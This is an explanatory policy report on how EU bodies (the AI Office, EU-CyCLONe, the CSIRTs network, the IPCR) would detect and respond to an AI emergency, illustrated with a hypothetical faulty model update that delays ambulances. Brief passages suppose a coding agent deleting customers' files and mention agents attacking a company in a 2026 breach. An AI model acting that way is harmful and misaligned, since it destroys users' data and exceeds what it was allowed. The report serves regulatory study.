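PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains that the powers will not apply until August 2027 to models that were on the market before August 2025. Few of today's most capable models are that old, but products may still use some of these older models.

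#### Requests for information

The AI Office's quickest tool is a request for information, and the Office sent its first requests within about three weeks of gaining the power. In the ambulance case, it could ask the American company what had changed in the update and which European customers had received it. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined just for refusing a request.

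However, a binding deadline cannot expire on the day the request is sent. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission runs evaluations and fining proceedings, time limits start on the next working day. If the AI Office sent a request with a six-hour deadline on a Friday afternoon, the six hours would begin on Monday. The provider could also ask for more time. In practice, a phone call to a cooperative provider would bring an answer sooner than a formal request.

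The regulation also provides for a direct connection between the provider's computers and the Commission's, which would supply information in real or near real time and could show whether a failure was spreading. The Commission has to define the method and duration first, so the connection would help in the first hours of an emergency only if the Commission had arranged it beforehand.

#### Evaluations

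RGPD's *Article 92*, a copy of the law on a legal website, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. It can check whether the provider complies with the Act if the information it requested is insufficient, or it can investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The second ground suits an emergency better because the AI Office does not have to request information and wait for a reply first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board.

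The Commission then adopts a decision stating what access it wants and by when. It can demand, for example, the weights, the source code, the servers that run the model and the same access as the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests the officials run. With this access, evaluators could compare the model before and after the update on thousands of emergency calls. They might find the fault within a day or two of starting, but proving a systemic risk at Union level would take much longer.

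The Commission can bring in outside experts to do the work. It normally has to publish a call for experts, but it can instead choose people from a standing list, if it has set one up, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people who know these models best work for the companies that make them or test models for those companies, so this safeguard may rule out some of the most useful candidates.

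#### Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation and copyright. The Commission can also ask for mitigation measures, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

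Article 93 requires an evaluation for mitigation but not for taking the whole model off the market, which is awkward in an emergency. A milder measure, such as restoring the previous version of the model, would need an evaluation if the Commission treated it as mitigation. The Commission could try to avoid this requirement by restricting only the new version, but it would still need evidence that the restriction was proportionate, because the provider could challenge it in court.

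Article 93 also does not list Article 55 among the duties the Commission can ask providers to comply with, so it offers no direct way to make a provider file a missing incident report. The Commission would have to request the same facts under Article 91 or seek a fine against the provider for breaching Article 55.

The provider normally has a right to be heard first. A recital in the copy of the Act on Springlex (2024) extends the product regulation's procedural rights to model providers, so the 10 working days to respond and the exception for urgent cases also apply to them. The AI Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's commitments binding. This may be the best route for a company that wants to cooperate, since it can start repairing the model while lawyers draft the commitments.

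The Commission could fine a provider that refused to carry out a measure, but it cannot itself turn off a model on American servers. It has even less control over a model whose weights anyone can download, because copies would keep running on other people's computers after the provider withdrew the model.

Taking a model off the market could cause an emergency of its own. If the American company cut off all European customers, the ambulance software would stop completely, along with any hospital, bank or government service that relied on the same model. The AI Office must notify national authorities before withdrawing an AI system, but Article 93 does not require it to do so before withdrawing a model, even though that could affect far more people. After an alert from the Scientific Panel, the AI Office must inform the AI Board of its measures, but the Board's members supervise AI and do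 not run hospitals or ambulance services.

#### Interim measures

The Commission can order interim measures against a model's provider, including keeping the model off the market. Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, it can do so before opening fining proceedings if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

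The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. In the ambulance case, the Commission might find that the American company had released the update without reassessing the risks. If the company had done everything the Act requires and the model failed anyway, the Commission could not use this power, however many patients were in danger, and would have to rely on Article 93.

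Providers could also challenge interim measures, which the AI Act's articles on models do not mention. The Commission created the power in a regulation based on two provisions about how to conduct evaluations and fining proceedings, so a provider could argue that the Commission gave itself more power than the legislators intended. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it restrict a model and that an interim measure only speeds this up. The provider could meanwhile ask the EU courts to suspend the measure. Even without a challenge, officials would need some days to gather the evidence and write a decision that a court would uphold.

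#### Fines

A fine cannot help in an emergency, but the prospect of one gives providers a reason to comply when the Commission uses its other powers. The maximum is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before deciding, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, and let it see the file. Disputes over business secrets in the file can add several weeks.

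### AI systems under the AI Office's supervision

The AI Office has broader powers over the AI systems it supervises, which are mainly those developed by the same company or group as the model they are built on. These would normally include a chatbot or coding agent that a model company sells under its own name. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026), the rules on this supervision began to apply on 2 August 2026, a few days after the amendments entered into force.

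The amended Article 75 leaves some AI systems to national authorities even when one company made both the model and the system. These are systems for critical infrastructure, systems for products with their own safety laws, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

In the ambulance case, the AI Office would supervise the model and national authorities would supervise the software, because different companies made them. If the American company sold the call-ranking software itself, the AI Office would supervise both. National authorities would supervise the ambulance services either way, because the AI Office is responsible for deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider.

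With these systems, the AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority. It can inspect a company's premises in the Union, seal its records and order it to keep data that might show what went wrong. To make a company carry out a corrective measure, it can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For models, Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for inspections or daily penalties.

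The AI Office may therefore do better to act against a system rather than the underlying model when it has the choice. If a company's own coding agent started deleting customers' files, the AI Office could order the company to correct or withdraw the agent and leave the model available to hospitals and other users. If the agent did not count as high-risk, though, the AI Office would have to find a breach of one of the few rules that apply to such agents.

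### Who would do the work

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026, days before the powers took effect. They have to follow every provider of a model with systemic risk, and an emergency would take many of them away from that work. The 2026 amendments require the Union to give the AI Office adequate resources, and a recital calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. Both leave the amount to the Union's budget procedure.

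Neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation requires the AI Office to have anyone on duty at night or at weekends. A report that arrived on a Saturday would be of little use if nobody read it until Monday, and under the implementing regulation a document counts as received only on the day the Commission acknowledges it. Staffing one desk around the clock would take at least five people, about a seventh of the unit. An on-call rota would be cheaper and would probably be enough for reports with deadlines of two days or more.

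The Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the Union. The Commission plans to support a European evaluation capacity from 2027, which would test models independently and warn of risks early. Companies would be its main users, but its results would also reach the AI Office through Model Reports, in which signatories of the Code must include any external evaluations they have.

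## EU-CyCLONe and the plan for cyber crises

The cybersecurity authorities should be easier to reach at weekends than the AI Office. The NIS2 Directive requires Member States to staff their computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) well enough to be available at all times, and companies must give warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. National officials can then pass information to the Council through the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe, although most of this cooperation above the national level is voluntary.

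An ordinary cyberattack shows how the system works. Suppose ambulance control rooms in Belgium, Spain and Poland run their call-ranking software on a Dutch cloud company's servers. At 08:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, the company discovers that criminals have encrypted the servers and are demanding a ransom. The software has stopped in all three countries, and dispatchers are ranking calls by hand.

### From the company to the national CSIRT

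Article 23 of NIS2 applies to "essential" and "important" entities, mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. They must report an incident that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to their services, financial loss to themselves or considerable damage to others. They may therefore have to report an intrusion that has not yet disrupted anything, whereas an incident is "serious" under the AI Act only if one of the four harms has occurred.

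The directive's text on EUR-Lex sets these deadlines:

| Report | Deadline | Latest time in the example | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the company becomes aware | Tuesday 2 March, 08:00 | Whether the company suspects a malicious act, and whether other countries could feel the effects |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after the company becomes aware | Thursday 4 March, 08:00 | First assessment of severity and impact, with technical traces of the attack if available |
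| Intermediate report | When the CSIRT or authority asks for one | Any time | Current status |
| Final report | One month after the incident notification | 4 April | Likely cause, countermeasures and cross-border impact |

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the company sends a progress report then and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. Companies that provide trust services, such as electronic signatures, must send the full notification within 24 hours if the incident affects those services.

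The early warning can be very short, but it gives officials a first indication of whether the problem crosses borders. The CSIRT should reply within 24 hours where possible, so the cloud company could have initial feedback by Wednesday morning, and advice on limiting the damage if it asked. Under NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability. Companies reporting incidents with AI models have only the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

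The cloud company would report in only one country. Under Article 26, a cloud provider falls under the jurisdiction of the Member State where it mainly makes its cybersecurity decisions, in this case the Netherlands. A provider from outside the Union must appoint a representative in one of the countries where it offers its services, and falls under that country's jurisdiction. The ambulance services would report in their own countries, if national law treats them as essential or important entities. The Dutch CSIRT might therefore know how the criminals got in, while the other three CSIRTs knew how long callers were waiting.

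Article 23 requires national authorities to inform the other affected Member States and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, of an incident without undue delay. The duty applies "where appropriate", and in particular when the incident concerns two or more Member States. After consulting the company concerned, the authorities can also warn the public or require the company to do so.

Companies often have to report the same attack under several laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for such reports, according to a study by the EU DSO Entity, the association of European electricity distributors, for its own information-sharing tool (*Feasibility study*, 2026). The Cyber Resilience Act, the Union's law on the security of digital products, separately requires software makers to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. ENISA, which was due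 to open a platform for these reports by 11 September 2026, must alert EU-CyCLONe to any that matter for managing a large-scale incident.

### The CSIRTs network

The CSIRTs network brings together the national teams and CERT-EU, which protects the Union's own institutions. The Commission takes part as an observer, and ENISA provides the secretariat. In the example, the Dutch team could share the internet addresses the attackers used, and the other teams could look for them in their hospitals' network records. If they found any, they could disconnect those hospitals before the criminals encrypted anything.

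Much of this work starts when a member requests it. A member that may be affected by an incident can ask the network to discuss it. A member can also ask for a coordinated response to an incident in its own country, which the others carry out "where possible". The network has no power to enter a company's systems or to make a national team disclose what it knows. Governments may hold back details that would embarrass them or reveal what their intelligence services can see.

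With ENISA's help, the network combines the national reports and presents the result to EU-CyCLONe. It also advises EU-CyCLONe on whether an incident may be large-scale. The attack on the Dutch company would probably qualify as large-scale within hours, because late ambulances are a significant impact and affect at least two Member States.

### How EU-CyCLONe works

The members of EU-CyCLONe are the national authorities that manage cyber crises, which in many countries means the national cybersecurity agency. The network began in 2020 and gained a legal basis when NIS2 entered into force on 16 January 2023, according to ENISA's web page *EU CyCLONe*. ENISA serves as the network's secretariat and supplies the secure tools members use to exchange information.

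The chair of EU-CyCLONe comes from the country that holds the six-month Presidency of the Council. In March 2027 that will be Lithuania, so a Lithuanian official would lead the work on the ambulance attack. The same government also chairs the Council's meetings, which makes it easier to keep ministers informed. But if a crisis began in the last week of June, the chair would change within days.

The Commission is a full member of EU-CyCLONe when a potential or ongoing large-scale incident has, or is likely to have, a significant impact on services that NIS2 covers, such as health care and cloud computing. Otherwise, it is an observer. It would therefore be a member in the ambulance case, but officials might first have to agree on how serious the incident was. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission's seat could give the Office one way to share what it knows with the network.

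EU-CyCLONe works at two levels of seniority. Officers regularly exchange information, and executives, usually the heads of the national authorities, deal with the larger decisions. ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) records that in 2025 the officers held four plenary meetings and the executives met in Krakow. EU-CyCLONe uses its own rules and standard operating procedures to settle matters that NIS2 does not prescribe, such as working modes for a crisis and a threshold for activating the network.

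Once active, EU-CyCLONe mainly assesses the consequences of the crisis. *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, a copy of the law on a private website, describes this in Recital 71 as an impact analysis that builds on the CSIRTs network's findings. For the ambulance attack, the analysis might cover how many control rooms had lost the software, how much longer callers were waiting and which other services relied on the Dutch company. EU-CyCLONe also writes situation reports and can give the Council an overview of what governments are telling the public.

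EU-CyCLONe cannot give orders. Article 16 of NIS2 gives it the tasks of assessing, proposing, coordinating and supporting. If it proposed that every hospital disconnect from the Dutch company, Poland could refuse even if Spain agreed. It also could not make the company restore the ambulance software before other customers' systems.

Leaving such decisions to governments makes sense because disconnecting a hospital can also harm patients, and national authorities are more likely to know which hospitals can manage without the service. This works less well when one country's delay endangers other countries, for example if an infected hospital network in Poland keeps spreading the malware to Spain. The other members could then only try to persuade the Polish authorities or take the matter to ministers.

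### From EU-CyCLONe to the Council

In the Council, the Horizontal Working Party on Cyber Issues, a group of national officials, usually handles cyber matters first. Ministers can request briefings from EU-CyCLONe, the Commission and the High Representative, who leads the Union's foreign policy. They would need these briefings mainly for decisions that cyber officials cannot take, such as imposing sanctions if a foreign government turned out to be behind the attack. In a major crisis, the Presidency can also activate the IPCR, which then uses EU-CyCLONe's reports.

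### The steps in the Cyber Blueprint

The Cyber Blueprint, which the Council adopted in June 2025, arranges all these activities into one sequence. Under its definitions, the encryption of the Dutch servers starts as an incident. It becomes a significant incident once it can severely disrupt the company's services, and a large-scale incident once it has a significant impact on two Member States. It would become a cyber crisis if, for example, the late ambulances seriously threatened public safety in several countries. The Blueprint gives no one the task of declaring a cyber crisis, so officials could disagree for some time about whether they were in one.

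The Council of the European Union recommends the following division of work:

| Stage | National authorities and CSIRTs network | EU-CyCLONe | Commission, High Representative and ENISA | Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Write national crisis plans; share information on threats | Agrees on a common scale of severity | Plan exercises and collect the lessons | Presidency may open a monitoring page on the IPCR web platform |
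| Detection | Share signs of a large-scale incident; CSIRTs network advises EU-CyCLONe | Decides whether to activate | ENISA advises both networks on the reports it receives | Follows developments |
| Response | Help victims; look for causes and remedies | Assesses the impact and proposes measures | Commission links cyber work with other crisis mechanisms; High Representative prepares diplomatic options | Decides on the political response |
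| Public communication | Each government informs its own public | Shares and compares national messages | Try to align their messages with those of governments | Can request an overview |
| Recovery | Restore essential services | Lists the lessons learned | ENISA builds the lessons into later exercises | Receives the lessons and may develop guidelines |

Under the Blueprint, the Commission's job in the response stage is to keep information flowing between EU-CyCLONe and the contact points for other crisis mechanisms, including those for health, and to propose a response plan that covers all the sectors involved. This would be especially important in the ambulance case, because cyber officials can work on the servers, but health ministries have to find other ways of handling emergency calls.

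Several tools that the Blueprint calls for do not exist yet or may be very new. The networks have until June 2027 to agree on the common scale of severity, which would be based on factors such as the effects on services and the number of organisations hit. Until they do, Belgium could rate an attack as critical while Spain rated it as moderate. Diagrams showing who sends what to whom were due by June 2026. The Commission has until the end of 2026 to propose a compatible set of secure communication tools, and the Council, the networks and the other main participants should agree on it by the end of 2027. If the attack of March 2027 also brought down the internet, officials would have to rely on whatever backup each country had arranged.

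#### What changed from the 2017 version

The 2025 Blueprint replaced a Commission recommendation from 2017. The earlier text already divided the work into technical, operational and political levels and left the main responsibility with Member States. But it predated EU-CyCLONe, NIS2 and the Cyber Solidarity Act, so the operational level had no permanent network with a legal basis. The Blueprint gives EU-CyCLONe that role and covers a crisis from preparation to recovery. It also adds work on secure communications and closer links with the armed forces and NATO.

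ENISA's *New Cyber Blueprint to Scale Up the EU Cybersecurity Crisis Management* (2025) welcomes the revision because it clarifies how the many bodies now involved should work together. The revision does not put any of them in charge of the others. According to a Council of the EU document, the mandate for the revision was for the Commission, the High Representative and ENISA to focus on supporting coordination across sectors. National governments seem to have wanted clearer procedures without giving EU bodies control.

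#### AI in the Blueprint

The Blueprint does not include the AI Office in its list of actors, and it never mentions AI or reports under the AI Act. Its third annex lists the laws that matter for cyber crises but omits the AI Act, although the Act had by then been in force for ten months. The Blueprint does recommend that everyone involved pass on signs of a possible large-scale incident, whatever the hazard. An AI Office official who suspected that a model was attacking computers could rely on that recommendation, but the Blueprint does not provide a named contact or a deadline.

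### Help under the Cyber Solidarity Act

The *Cyber Solidarity Act* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) adds funding and practical help to this coordination. Its legal basis is the treaty articles on industrial competitiveness and the Union's financial rules, which suits a law that mainly offers services to governments. A recital in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, an unofficial copy of the Act, states that Member States receive emergency support only at their own request.

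#### The alert system

The European Cybersecurity Alert System is meant to detect attacks early. It has national cyber hubs, which analyse data on threats, and cross-border hubs, which bring together national hubs from at least three Member States. A hub might notice the same attackers probing companies in several countries before the companies do. If a cross-border hub learns of a possible large-scale incident, it must pass the relevant information to national authorities and the Commission through EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs network without undue delay. In 2025, ENISA and the CSIRTs network were still checking guidelines for making the hubs' systems work together.

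#### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The Reserve gives governments access to private incident-response companies that the Union has vetted and contracted in advance. A Member State can request help for organisations in critical sectors, and CERT-EU can do so for the Union's institutions. Some countries outside the Union can also use the Reserve. The requesting state also informs the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe, and the Blueprint sets a target of sending help within 24 hours of the state's request.

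In the ambulance case, these experts could examine the encrypted servers, look for copies of the data and help restore the software. They would be less useful against a fault in an AI model. They specialise in break-ins, so they may not know why a model has started to misjudge strokes, and they would not normally have access to its weights.

ENISA runs the Reserve, which replaced an earlier support programme and became fully operational at the start of 2026. In 2025, ENISA helped respond to four incidents, three under the old programme and one under the Reserve. It reports a satisfaction score of 5 out of 5 for its incident support, but four incidents are too few to show how the Reserve would cope with many requests at once. ENISA also used an urgent procurement procedure to make support available to Ukraine and Moldova. Moldova particularly needed cover around its September 2025 elections.

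Most of the services ENISA delivered that year were preventive, including 23 exercises and 75 penetration tests, in which experts try to break into an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. A government that does not need all the incident-response help the Union has set aside for it can exchange the rest for preventive services like these. This avoids waste, but the country might then have less help available if it is attacked later.

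ENISA signed agreements with the Commission worth €28.1 million in 2025 for the Reserve and other work, slightly more than it committed from its own budget that year. The Reserve depends heavily on this temporary money. The unit that runs it has only four permanent posts, and most of the staff are on contracts tied to the agreements. ENISA reports that this makes senior experts hard to recruit and leads to high turnover.

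#### Incident reviews

After a significant or large-scale incident, the Commission or EU-CyCLONe can ask ENISA to review its causes, its impact and the response. The Member State concerned must approve the review. This requirement protects sensitive information but also allows a government to block an inquiry into its own mistakes. ENISA held a workshop on the review procedure in November 2025 and was still finalising the procedure when it reported on that year. No review appears to have taken place so far.

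### What the exercises have tested

The Union has practised its response far more in exercises than in real crises. The largest exercise, Cyber Europe, takes place every two years. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) describes the latest, held on 10 and 11 June with more than 5,000 participants. In the scenario, attackers disrupted port logistics and ship navigation, stopped cross-border trains and locked transport authorities out of their systems, and activists used stolen passenger data to spread disinformation. Participants came from governments and the private sector, and the partner countries included the United Kingdom and Ukraine, according to Agence Europe's *EU tests cybersecurity reserve in joint exercise*.

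This exercise tested the new Blueprint at all three levels. It was also the first Cyber Europe exercise to test the Reserve, with players following ENISA's procedure for requesting help. ENISA said it would evaluate the exercise and describe the weaknesses in after-action reports. The number of participants doesn't show how well they did, so judging their performance will have to wait for those findings.

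The scenario was also easier to classify than many AI emergencies would be. In ENISA's outline, attackers cause the damage, and the victims are transport organisations that cybersecurity authorities already know. The authorities don't have to work out whether a model has failed on its own, or persuade its provider to explain a recent update.

One of the smaller exercises, BlueOLEx, is for the executives of EU-CyCLONe, who have held it every year since 2019, according to Capacity Media's *EU tests cyber crisis response in major BlueOlex security exercise*. The 2024 edition in Rome continued the scenario of that year's Cyber Europe. Technical experts attended only as observers, according to ENISA's *BlueOLEx 2024 exercise* (2024). The lessons contributed to the revision of the Blueprint. In 2025 the executives met in Nicosia, where they also discussed with companies how to work together during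 a large incident.

Until 2025 the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe practised their operating procedures in separate exercises. That year ENISA combined these in an online exercise called SOPEx, which was sensible because the networks have to exchange information quickly in a real incident. Denmark, which held the Presidency in the second half of the year, added a discussion exercise for the Council's cyber working party. ENISA calls it the first exercise on coordinating a cyber crisis at the upper political level, though the Union had already had a plan for cyber crises for eight years.

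### How well the system works in practice

Real incidents have so far tested only parts of the system. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. No attacker was involved. It probably met the Union's definition of a large-scale incident, since it disrupted services in many Member States, but it is debatable whether it was also a cyber crisis, because most organisations recovered within days. Ruohonen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there had still been no truly pan-European cyber crisis.

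Their statement still seems to hold in December 2026. ENISA's account of 2025 describes individual incidents but no cyber crisis across the Union, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 attacked one company. However, outsiders cannot easily check how EU-CyCLONe has handled real incidents. The network must report on its work to the European Parliament and the Council every 18 months, but the Austrian parliament's catalogue lists the second report (EU-CyCLONe, 2026) as LIMITE, a marking the Council uses for documents it does not release to the general public.

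The available figures suggest that governments are cooperating more. According to Ruohonen et al., the Commission's impact assessment for the new cybersecurity laws found that Member States shared information only on an ad hoc basis and left cross-border effects out of their risk analyses. By 2025, 24 Member States were contributing to the quarterly joint report on cyber threats that ENISA helps to produce, up from 11 the year before. Governments are willing to share information for this report, but they have weeks to decide what to include, and sharing it within hours during an attack is much harder.

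In 2025, Member States rated the quality of ENISA's situation and threat reports at an average of 3.5 out of 5. The agency's target was for 80% of them to give a score above 4. In a separate survey, recipients rated the timeliness of its reports at 3.9, but only 49 of the 660 people asked replied.

Differences between countries may be a more serious weakness. Ruohonen and his colleagues expected Member States to organise their cybersecurity authorities in very different ways. *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026), from the EU's security research institute, EUISS, confirms that countries still apply NIS2 unevenly. EU-CyCLONe can only combine what its members know, so if the Polish authorities had no reliable reports from ambulance services, the European assessment would understate the danger in Poland.

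*Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, by Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, lists the exploitation of weaknesses in European coordination as one of its main observations on that year's attacks. It also describes the Commission's response, a package of legal changes proposed in January 2026. Under the package, ENISA would take a more active part in both networks and build shared collections of threat intelligence with bodies such as Europol, the EU's police agency. This could reduce the differences in what countries know, although national authorities would still decide how to use the information.

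ENISA may not have enough people for a larger role. The think tank interface questions whether the agency can manage its existing tasks, and points out that newer EU cybersecurity bodies contest its influence. According to ENISA's own figures, the unit that runs the secretariats of both networks, along with several other services, had 15 posts in 2025 but the equivalent of only 11.3 people at work. The agency wants to bring in experts from Member States and train colleagues from other units to help during busy periods. That would be cheaper than a larger permanent secretariat, but in a crisis lasting several weeks those colleagues would also have their own work to do.

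## Political coordination in the Council

When a crisis calls for political decisions in several countries at once, the Union can use the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR). The country that holds the Council's Presidency uses it to bring governments and EU institutions together to agree on a response. Cyber officials can work out how far an attack has spread, but they cannot speak for health ministers or negotiate with a foreign government. The IPCR covers crises of every kind, so officials would not first have to settle whether a faulty AI model counts as a cybersecurity incident.

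The Council of the EU's web page *The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)* traces the arrangements to the terrorist attacks and the Indian Ocean tsunami of the early 2000s. The Council set up a first version in 2006, replaced it with the more flexible IPCR in 2013 and set out the IPCR in a legal act in 2018.

In this version of the ambulance example, the American company's faulty model update is the cause. If the trouble began in December 2026, Ireland would decide whether to use the IPCR because it would hold the Council Presidency.

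### What counts as a crisis

*Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993* (2018) defines a crisis as a situation with "such a wide-ranging impact or political significance" that it requires timely coordination and response at the Union's political level. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or countries, and political significance alone is enough. It is rather circular, since a crisis is whatever needs political coordination, and in practice the Presidency judges whether a situation needs it.

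This flexibility suits an AI emergency because Irish officials could respond to the late ambulances before anyone had shown that the model had caused the delays. But the Presidency could also wait if it found the evidence weak. Belgium could then force an activation only by invoking the solidarity clause, which has much stricter conditions.

### Monitoring, information sharing and full activation

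The Decision provides for two modes of activation: information sharing and full activation. The Council can also open a monitoring page without activating the IPCR, and its infographic *How the IPCR crisis response mechanism works* lists this as a third mode.

| Mode | Who decides | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The Council's General Secretariat, in agreement with the Presidency | A page on the IPCR web platform where governments and EU bodies share reports they already have |
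| Information sharing | The Presidency; or the General Secretariat, the Commission's departments and the EU's diplomatic service by agreement, in consultation with the Presidency | New analytical reports for the Council; round tables if the Presidency wants them |
| Full activation | The Presidency | The same reports, plus round tables that draft proposals for ministers |

Any Member State can invite the Presidency to activate the IPCR. A Member State, the Commission's departments or the EU's diplomatic service can request a monitoring page. The AI Office could prompt such a request from within the Commission, but a national market surveillance authority would have to persuade its own government to make one.

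The Irish Presidency would consult the Commission, the High Representative and, "as appropriate", the affected countries before deciding whether to activate the IPCR. The Decision sets no time limit for these consultations, and a few phone calls could be enough. The Presidency can later switch the IPCR between its two modes at any point, and it consults again before deciding when to end the activation.

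A Presidency might hesitate because activation attracts attention and could alarm the public. It therefore helps that the three administrations can agree among themselves to start sharing information. But they would be unlikely to do so against the Presidency's clear wishes, because it would chair the meetings that followed.

### Round tables, reports and the web platform

The IPCR's main tool is the round table, an informal crisis meeting that the Presidency chairs. The Presidency must invite the Commission, the diplomatic service and the office of the European Council's President. It chooses the other participants, who can include affected countries, outside experts and foreign governments. Ireland could ask the American company to explain its update at a meeting with emergency doctors and AI Office officials.

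In information-sharing mode, the participants mainly review the situation, work out what they still need to know and consider whether full activation is needed. In full mode, they draft proposals for action, which normally go through Coreper, the committee of the Member States' ambassadors to the EU, before ministers decide. Coreper oversees the IPCR because it deals with every area of EU policy and can meet quickly. If a crisis is serious enough, the heads of state or government can decide in the European Council.

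The participants work from Integrated Situational Awareness and Analysis (ISAA) reports. The Commission and the diplomatic service write these using information from governments and EU agencies, and the Presidency tells them what politicians need to know. A report covers the current situation, the measures already taken and how the crisis may develop. In the ambulance case, it might give the number of delayed calls in each country, list other products that use the model and assess whether they are likely to fail too.

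The Commission and the diplomatic service may not be able to find all this out. Member States only have to "endeavour" to contribute, and the treaties allow them to withhold information if they consider that disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. The two bodies also have to produce the reports with their existing staff. If Spain has no figures on delayed calls, or the American company has not answered the AI Office, the report can do little more than note the gap.

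Between meetings, officials exchange documents on a protected web platform. The General Secretariat, Member States, the Commission, the diplomatic service and EU agencies each designate the people who may use it. Anyone else needs Coreper's permission to see the information. An AI regulator could miss a discussion about its own field if its government had given access only to the interior ministry. Information above the EU's lowest level of classification must be sent through other channels, and this would probably include much of the intelligence on a suspected attacker. The Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC) is a 24-hour contact point.

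### What the IPCR can and cannot do

Full activation should give ambassadors and ministers a shared picture of the crisis, a set of options and draft decisions. In the ambulance case, ministers could agree to return to ranking calls by hand in all three countries on the same day. They could also approach the US government together if the company was slow to cooperate. The Decision makes a common communication strategy part of the response. Without one, people may hesitate to call an ambulance if governments contradict each other about whether the service is safe.

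For cyber crises, the Council of the European Union recommends that round tables identify gaps in the response, ask specific EU bodies to deal with them and have those bodies report back at a later meeting. The same method would work for a faulty AI model. For example, a round table could ask the AI Office to find out whether the previous version of the model was still available and safe.

The IPCR gives nobody new powers. The Presidency cannot send Spanish ambulances to Belgium, order Polish control rooms to switch off their software, or make the American company restore the old version. The Commission could use its powers under the AI Act against the company, and national governments could instruct their own services. An agreement in the Council would help mainly by getting the Commission and national governments to act at the same time.

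A round table would also let the Commission hear from the ministries whose services relied on the model before it had the model taken off the European market.

### How ARGUS and the diplomatic service contribute

The Commission and the diplomatic service each have their own crisis arrangements, which can supply information for the IPCR. ARGUS, which dates from a 2005 Commission policy paper, is the Commission's general alert system. Officials can use it to warn each other about a crisis that affects several sectors, or about a foreseeable threat. The Commission can also use it to bring together the relevant departments and commissioners' offices to decide what to do.

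ARGUS may be the quickest route from the AI Office to the Council. The AI Office might know about the model update while the Commission's health department was hearing from national ministries about late ambulances. Once their officials shared this information, they could link the update to the delays and ask the Presidency for a monitoring page the same day. This would depend on someone at the AI Office recognising that a complaint about a model's performance might indicate an emergency in a hospital or control room.

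The European External Action Service, the Union's diplomatic service, has a Crisis Response Centre that works around the clock. The centre deals mainly with emergencies that threaten staff in the Union's delegations or EU citizens abroad. The service can also draw on its Single Intelligence Analysis Capacity, which receives intelligence from Member States. The service would be most useful if the cause of an AI emergency lay outside the Union. Its delegation in Washington could talk to American officials, and its analysts could look for signs that a foreign state had tampered with the model. If the company's engineers had caused the emergency by mistake, the service would probably have less to add.

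### The solidarity clause

Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, known as the solidarity clause, commits the Union and its Member States to act together when a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster strikes one of them. *Council Decision 2014/415/EU* sets out how the Union does its part. It defines a disaster as any situation that has or may have a severe impact on people, the environment or property. An AI failure that delayed treatment for thousands of stroke patients could well qualify, even if the fault was on a server in the United States, because the Decision applies wherever a disaster originates.

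The conditions for invoking the clause are harder to meet. A government must first have used the means available at national and EU level, and then judge that the crisis clearly overwhelms its capacity to respond. Belgium could hardly argue this while its dispatchers could still rank calls by hand. It would have a much better case if the same model had also brought down hospitals and payment systems, and help from other countries had not been enough.

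The procedure has four main steps:

1. The country's political authorities address their request to the Presidency and, through the ERCC, to the President of the Commission.
2. The Presidency immediately activates the IPCR in full mode, if it is not already in that mode, and informs all Member States. It has no discretion to refuse.
3. The Commission and the High Representative identify the EU instruments and military capabilities that could help, advise the Council on whether existing instruments are enough and produce regular ISAA reports. They can also propose exceptional measures.
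4. The IPCR stays in full mode until the country indicates that it no longer needs the clause.

The clause provides no extra money, and the other Member States choose how to help. It is separate from the Union's mutual defence clause in Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union.

No Member State appears ever to have invoked the solidarity clause. The Presidency decided on all the activations on the Council's list. A government facing an AI emergency could get the Council's attention much more easily with a request to the Presidency than by invoking the clause.

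### How quickly the Council has acted

The Council has used the IPCR often enough to give some idea of its speed. The table shows a selection of cases.

| Crisis | First use of the IPCR | Full activation |
|---|---|---|
| Migration and refugee crisis of 2015 | October 2015, information sharing | November 2015, still in force |
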